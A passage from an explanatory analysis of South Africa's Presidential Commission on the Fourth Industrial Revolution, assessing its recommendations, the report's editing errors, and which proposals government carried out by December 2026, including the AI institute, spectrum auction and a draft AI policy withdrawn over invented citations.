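Critics of the wider 4IR idea have made a broader version of this complaint. Gillwald, as Moll quotes her, called the World Economic Forum's campaign "one of the most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time". She thought it filled a gap in countries that had not publicly invested in their own plans. Castel-Branco and Dawson (2022), in The Conversation's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, quoted a speaker who found the idea seductive because it lets people discuss progress "without having to grapple with power". The Commission is open to this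 criticism because it took its definition (with amendments), its readiness category, its main rankings and its job forecasts from the Forum.

Its defenders can point to a wider membership and process. Chiwewe and Marivate describe the commissioners as leaders from academia, business and civil society, and Engineering News' *Presidential Commission Report on 4IR to head to Cabinet* describes the report as the result of extensive research and talks with many sectors. But the recommendations are a better guide than membership or meetings, which are poor evidence either way.

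Only some of the Commission's recommendations favoured the big operators. It wanted high-demand spectrum released faster, from which Vodacom and MTN stood to gain, but it also wanted faster licensing of the planned wholesale network, which would put some of that spectrum in other hands. It wanted the state to own data centres and undersea cables, and local owners to hold at least 70% of critical minerals and strategic mining licences. Its call to regulate and tax foreign platforms might well suit a local pay-television company, but it would also suit a finance ministry.

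Labour and social science also got more space than the membership would suggest. The Commission proposed:

- a flagship social science research programme on 4IR
- a social protection scheme for people in small firms and the informal sector
- the use of part of the unemployment insurance fund to retrain claimants within their six months of benefits
- collective representation of workers, and talks between labour and business on a "just transition"

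Most of the protections are vague. The Commission gave no contribution rate or benefit level for the social protection scheme. It was more definite about gig work, the short jobs that people find through online platforms. It wanted labour law to recognise gig work as legitimate, and it wanted incentives for companies that build the platforms. It wrote that gig work needs new labour and tax law, but did not say what minimum pay or cover a worker should get.

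A critic like Moll would object to the aim itself. In *Fourth industrial revolution*, a 2022 interview, Moll said that more and more people were being forced into unstable service work, but the Commission listed the gig economy among the emerging sectors that deserve investment. The disagreement is about whether workers get enforceable rights before the platforms grow or have to bargain for them afterwards, not about whether technology can help workers. The activist and scholar Trevor Ngwane, whom Castel-Branco and Dawson cite, thinks it can, for instance by reducing drudgery.

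### Whether the law could keep up

Ngcobo, the Webber Wentzel lawyer, thought the report made several strategic recommendations but needed "agile policy and regulation" to follow it. This matters because many of the proposals depend on new law and would be delayed if it took years to pass. The Commission wanted changes to the Skills Development Act, the Immigration Act, labour law and intellectual property law, and a review of all the statutes on its list.

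The Commission had seen the problem, as Ngcobo acknowledged. It called for "radical innovation" in the speed of lawmaking and warned that technology would probably have moved on by the end of a policy cycle. It proposed building up the state's ability to spot new technologies early and testing products and policies on a small scale first.

But the Commission also wanted to slow lawmaking down. It wanted every new policy and regulation to go through the government's socio-economic impact assessment, which looks for unnecessary costs and unintended effects, and through extensive consultation that included people in rural areas with no internet access. These are good safeguards, but they take time, and the Commission did not say which laws could take a shorter route.

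Ngcobo also wanted assurance that the several new funds and state bodies the Commission proposed would be safe from mismanagement, a recurring problem in South Africa. The Diagnostic Report's long list has separate entries for a 4IR fund, a risk capital fund, an innovation fund and a "Risk-Fund", some of which may be the same fund under different names. The Commission did recommend pooling funds that duplicate one another. It also wanted a state-owned digital Post Bank "sustained through funds from" the national student aid scheme and payments by government departments, but did not explain what would happen to students' money if the bank failed.

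Ngcobo also thought the consultation had been limited. The Commission had heard from many organisations, but it described its consultations as initial and said more would follow, so it had not yet taken a finished set of proposals back to them. It left the detail to implementation strategies over the following year. Ngcobo wanted that detail sooner because she thought public support and accountability depended on it.

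### Errors and odd proposals

The Diagnostic Report is badly edited. Besides the "first draft" notice and the expired feedback deadline, it has two unfinished sentences in its final chapter. One reads, "The first draft attempts to establish a framework and identify". The section on consultation still has a bracketed note in place of the dates and channels for feedback.

Some of the wording is hard to follow. In a passage on economic growth, "exchange, food provision and settlement" seems to mean trade, catering and accommodation. The report describes fluorine as having "extraordinary concoction properties", which presumably means chemical properties. An appendix on jobs, taken from a study of the future of work, lists "mediocre teachers" among the roles in decline.

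The sources are also uneven. The Summary Report's footnotes for two well-known books on technology lead to online summaries rather than the books, and one item in the Diagnostic Report's reference list is a link to a Google Docs file.

Most of these faults are embarrassing but harmless. The Summary Report's two competitiveness rankings, for example, look contradictory but come from successive years. The Diagnostic Report makes a more serious error when it gives agriculture 16% of the economy, twice the share of mining. The true figure is under 3%. The error matters because agriculture was one of the sectors in which the Commission wanted to invest.

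The best excuse is that the Commission openly called the report a draft. This is less persuasive because the report was published seven months after the date on its cover, and Cabinet approved it in between. It also helps that the Summary Report, which most readers would use, is considerably cleaner.

The more unusual proposals need to be judged separately, because a strange idea can still be good. A satellite for southern Africa could reach villages where masts are unprofitable, and free access for marginalised communities would address the problem Gillwald raised. But the Commission predicted a "significant increase" in regional output without giving a figure or a cost, and its list of services for those communities includes smart learning, "smart ammunition" and smart minerals.

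The proposed blockchain for musicians' royalties also responds to a real grievance about late payment. A shared ledger could speed up payment once everyone agrees on what is owed, but it cannot show whether a radio station reported every song it played or who owns the rights to each one. The Commission did not say who would check this.

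## What government carried out

Government meant to approve a plan for implementing the Commission's report by March 2021, but it seems to have missed that date. *Addendum A* (2022), a scorecard of digital targets on the website of the Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party, notes that officials had drafted a plan but had not yet implemented it. It rated the target "somewhat achieved". It is unclear whether anyone ever approved the draft.

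There is no sign that government ever set up the Coordination Council, although Marwala had said nothing else could go ahead without it. The Commission gradually became inactive, with no clear end. It doesn't appear to have produced another report after 2020, though Chiwewe and Marivate still listed it in 2025 among the bodies that oversee AI in South Africa.

Other bodies have since done parts of the Council's job. An interministerial committee is supposed to keep departments aligned on science and technology, and the President holds a meeting on innovation every two years. The National Advisory Council on Innovation, which advises the science minister, has written its own strategic framework for AI, according to a budget debate in the Parliament of South Africa (2025). The minister said the framework would support the communications department, which leads on AI. Even so, two departments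 were writing AI strategies, the kind of duplication the Council was meant to prevent.

The closest substitute is a national AI forum of officials, researchers, companies and civil society. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' announcement, *Communications and Digital Technologies on launch of national AI stakeholder forum*, mentions no budget, trade unions or authority over other departments.

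### The AI Institute as built

By September 2022, the government had a plan for an AI institute. TechCentral's *SA government to establish artificial intelligence institute* (2022) linked the plan to better teaching of robotics and coding in public schools. In November, the Department launched the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa (AIISA) with the University of Johannesburg and Tshwane University of Technology.

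The institute is the outcome that can most plausibly be credited to the Commission. ITWeb reported that Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, by then the communications minister, tied its launch directly to the Commission's report, and no plan for such an institute seems to predate the Commission.

The institute combines features of the different versions in the report. At the launch, Marwala said it would deal with ethical issues but leave basic research to the universities, which is almost exactly what the Diagnostic Report's infrastructure chapter proposed. That chapter also called for a founding law, but AIISA does not appear to have one. It is a partnership between a department and universities, based in the University of Johannesburg's business school. This arrangement allowed it to open quickly but leaves it dependent on its partners' goodwill, and its research does not seem to be "embedded within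 the state", as the Commission wanted.

Marwala, the Commission's deputy chair, was still vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg at the time, though about to leave. He had therefore helped to recommend an institute that his own university then hosted. The university had also helped to provide resources for the Commission. Ntshavheni pointed out that the two founding universities have the most students from historically disadvantaged backgrounds. That is a good reason to put training there, but little evidence of where the country's best AI research was.

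The institute works through hubs that specialise in particular industries. At the launch, Ntshavheni said the Johannesburg hub would cover fields ranging from retail and digital mining to criminal justice. The Tshwane hub, which was due to open early in 2023, would cover cars, tourism, farming and healthcare, among others. By April 2024 the Department was describing the hubs more narrowly, with Johannesburg focused on manufacturing and Tshwane mainly on cars, according to Mining Weekly's *DCDT to establish artificial intelligence advisory panel*.

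The Department also promised two more hubs by the end of May 2024, one for agriculture at the Central University of Technology in the Free State and one for defence at the Military Academy in Saldanha. The Department wanted at least 11 hubs in total. Chiwewe and Marivate later wrote that the institute was at four universities, including one in the Free State and one in the Western Cape, so both hubs may well have opened. But their account is weak evidence of which hubs were running, because they also dated all four to 2022, when there were only two.

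The institute's budget, staff numbers and results are unclear, and public accounts of it mostly describe hubs it planned to open. The Department's 2024 discussion document listed "capacitating" the institute as a goal, which suggests that it did not yet have what it needed.

In a parliamentary reply reported by iAfrica, the science minister, Blade Nzimande, said government had invested R484 million over four years, or about R121 million a year, in AI, blockchain and related technologies. The money went to a research programme on digital technologies and to the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, a university network with a name similar to AIISA's, rather than to AIISA itself. Ntshavheni noted in *Remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) regulation while encouraging innovation* that the network dates from 2011, so it was not a result of the Commission's work.

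It is less clear whether the research programme resulted from the Commission's work. The science department launched it in 2021 with the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. Chiwewe and Marivate connect the department's ten-year plan to the Commission's call for AI research within the state, but they also trace the plan to a 2019 white paper that was finished before the Commission had presented a draft.

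### An AI policy with invented sources

The Commission had asked for ethical principles on AI and a review of the law, but government took almost four years to publish even a framework. In 2023 the communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, said his department was working on a national AI plan. His speech, *Address by Minister Mondli Gungubele on Building an AI-Powered Future for Africa* (2023), quotes the Commission's advice to use AI to save energy, but focuses much more on ChatGPT and other generative AI (systems that produce text or images). He also mentioned lawyers whom a court had rebuked over a "bogus case" from ChatGPT, and warned that people remain ethically responsible when they use such tools.

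In April 2024 the Department held a summit on a discussion document. Gungubele appointed Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, to lead a task force that would suggest members for an expert council. The Department's policy framework followed in August, although the OECD's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Institute of South Africa* dates it to October. The Department received 32 submissions on the framework and used them to write a full policy.

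The government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on 10 April 2026, with comments due by 10 June. The draft proposed an AI ombudsperson and an AI Ethics Board. It would also have regulated AI according to risk, starting with uses whose risks were "unacceptable". This went well beyond the Commission's recommendations, which did not include banning any uses of AI.

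The Department planned to implement the policy over three financial years, but the first, 2025/26, had ended ten days before publication. The first task for that year was to finalise the policy. The Department planned to secure funding only in the second year, so this plan, like the Commission's, started without a budget.

News24, a South African news site, then found that several of the academic journals in the draft national AI policy's reference list did not exist. On 26 April, sixteen days after the draft was published, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing it. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, gives his full statement. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported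 on 5 June that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal. The formal notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end.

The Department told MPs in late May that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document and that it had suspended two of them while it investigated. Malatsi admitted that nobody in his office had checked each reference and that the Department had no system for detecting undeclared AI use. ITWeb reported that some MPs worried the two officials were scapegoats. That is a fair worry, since the draft had also passed through Cabinet.

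The invented references delayed the policy by at least a year. In May, the Department hoped to open a new draft for comment in January 2027. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September, Malatsi was promising only to get it to Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the drafting team had until 30 November, and that the public could comment only after Cabinet had seen the draft. The invented references do not prove that the proposals were bad, and Fasken expected the next draft to take much the same direction because the 2024 framework still stands.

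No new draft of the AI policy had appeared by early December. In late November, officials told MPs that they had no mandate to discuss the rewrite, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The MPs' committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

Malatsi appointed an unpaid panel of experts from 1 May to help with the rewrite. The CSIR, the public research council that employs one of them, listed six members, including Marivate and Alison Gillwald, who had warned in 2019 that 4IR was distracting government from inclusion (CSIR, 2026). Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, was not on that list but was chairing the panel by November, so he presumably joined later.

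Rosman also addressed the delegation that Ramaphosa took to Silicon Valley from 15 to 21 November. The trip's official purpose was to learn about AI and inform South Africa's approach to it, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley* (2026). Rosman told the delegation that South Africa did not need to build everything itself but should choose deliberately which abilities to develop at home and where to rely on partners. He thought the next two to five years would be decisive and said the country lacked "the luxury of spending another five years just discussing" first steps, according to SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026). The commission's 2020 report to the President had made a similar case for urgency.

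At Microsoft, the President discussed data sovereignty, skills and the company's investment in South Africa. SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026) describes the talks as exploring opportunities, so they do not count as delivery.

### Data, spectrum and prices

Government adopted only part of the Commission's thinking on data ownership. In April 2021 the Department published a draft policy on data and cloud computing under which data generated in South Africa would belong to South Africa. The draft also proposed a large state data centre, built on the capacity of Sentech and Broadband Infraco. Cabinet had still not approved the draft when Gungubele spoke in 2023. Government adopted the final policy in 2024, without the sweeping claim of ownership.

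The Commission's report probably influenced the draft policy, which is very similar and came only six months later. But the final policy is closer to the Commission's wish to share data than to its wish to own it. Personal data was already protected by the Protection of Personal Information Act, which Parliament passed in 2013. Most of the Act took effect in July 2020, before Ramaphosa received the Commission's final report.

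Private companies had also begun building data centres without waiting for the state. Microsoft opened one in South Africa in 2019, and its local chief executive called it the first in the country by a "hyperscaler", one of the giant cloud companies.

The spectrum auction is the clearest success on infrastructure. The communications regulator, the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa, completed it in March 2022 and raised R14.4 billion, with Vodacom and MTN each paying more than R5 billion. The auction did what the Commission had asked, but it would very probably have happened without the Commission. The minister sent the regulator her policy direction in late July 2019, less than four months after Ramaphosa named the Commission's members. The regulator invited bids on 2 October 2020, three weeks before the Gazette published the Commission's report, and lawsuits then held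 up the process.

The Commission also wanted government to license the wholesale wireless network faster, but the regulator never licensed it and government gave up on the idea. In October 2026, Vodacom was proposing to run satellite services on the spectrum set aside for the network, TechCentral reported.

Mobile data got cheaper, mainly because the competition authorities told Vodacom and MTN in December 2019 to cut their prices. In April 2020, before the Commission's report came out, Vodacom reduced the price of its monthly one-gigabyte bundle from R149 to R99. Government wanted South Africa to be among the ten cheapest countries in Africa for mobile data by 2024, but the Democratic Alliance scorecard ranked it about 136th in the world in 2022 and still outside Africa's top ten.

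### Schools, SETAs and visas

Ramaphosa announced in February 2020 that 200 schools would start teaching coding and robotics to their youngest pupils that year, and that government would introduce the subject fully by 2022. Government missed that date, and Chiwewe and Marivate wrote in 2025 that the science and education departments were still working to bring the subject into the curriculum. The Department of Basic Education had begun this work before the Commission reported, so the Commission supported an existing plan.

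Adult training has a similar gap between targets and results. The Department aims to train 500,000 people in digital skills, but it is unclear how many have finished a course or found work afterwards. In April 2026, Deputy President Paul Mashatile launched a smaller project, a 4IR laboratory and training centre for artisans in Mpumalanga province, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

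Parliament does not seem to have passed the amendment requiring SETAs to spend a set, rising share of their budgets on 4IR. Individual SETAs may have spent more on digital courses anyway, but without an agreed definition of 4IR training, nobody could tell whether that spending reached 20% of their budgets, let alone 50%.

Government achieved much of what the Commission wanted on visas without the amendment to the Immigration Act that the Commission had proposed. The amendment was unnecessary because section 19(4) already lets the home affairs minister decide by notice which skills are critical. The minister published new lists in 2022 and 2023 that include several technology jobs. In October 2024 the Department of Home Affairs introduced a points system for work visas and a visa for remote workers.

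Operation Vulindlela also has a strong claim to the credit for the spectrum auction and skilled-worker visa reforms. The Presidency and the National Treasury started this joint unit in October 2020, the month the Gazette published the report, to push through a short list of economic reforms that included both. The unit had the backing of the President and the finance ministry, which the Coordination Council would have needed, and it had far fewer things to do.

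### What the Commission can take credit for

There is little evidence that government acted on two of the Summary Report's recommendations. It is unclear whether government built anything that matches the first, a platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials. The second concerned incentives. Companies can deduct 150% of approved research costs from their taxable income, and a government programme supports joint research by universities and industry, but both schemes are older than the Commission.

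The AI Institute is the strongest evidence of the Commission's influence, followed by the 2021 draft policy on data. The evidence that the Commission influenced the AI policy is weaker. Gungubele said in 2024 that the report guided South Africa's approach, and the withdrawn draft AI policy lists it as a source, but alongside African Union, UNESCO and OECD documents on AI. By then ChatGPT had prompted governments around the world to write AI policies, and South Africa would probably have written one without the report.

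The table gives the position in early December 2026. It covers the Summary Report's eight recommendations, with the larger ones split into parts.

| Recommendation | What government did | Date | Outcome | Planned before the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital: coding and robotics in schools | Started a phased introduction | From 2020 | Partial | Yes |
| Human capital: SETA spending on 4IR | Apparently passed no quota; actual spending unclear | None | Unknown | No |
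| Human capital: visas for skilled migrants | Updated the critical skills list; added a points system and remote-work visa | 2022 to 2024 | Partial | Partly |
| AI institute | Launched AIISA with two universities; later hubs and results unclear | November 2022 | Partial | No |
| Platform for advanced manufacturing and new materials | Unclear | None | Unknown | Unclear |
| Secure and available data | Adopted a data and cloud policy without the broad ownership claim | 2024 | Partial | Unclear |
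| Incentives for future industries | Kept older research incentives; new ones unclear | None | Unknown | Yes, the older schemes |
| Infrastructure: release of spectrum | Held an auction that raised R14.4 billion | March 2022 | Completed | Yes |
| Infrastructure: wholesale wireless network | Never licensed it | None | Dropped | Yes |
| Policy and law: AI | Published a framework, then a draft policy that it withdrew | August 2024; April to June 2026 | Partial | No |
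| Coordination Council | Apparently never set it up; launched a weaker AI forum | None | Dropped | No |
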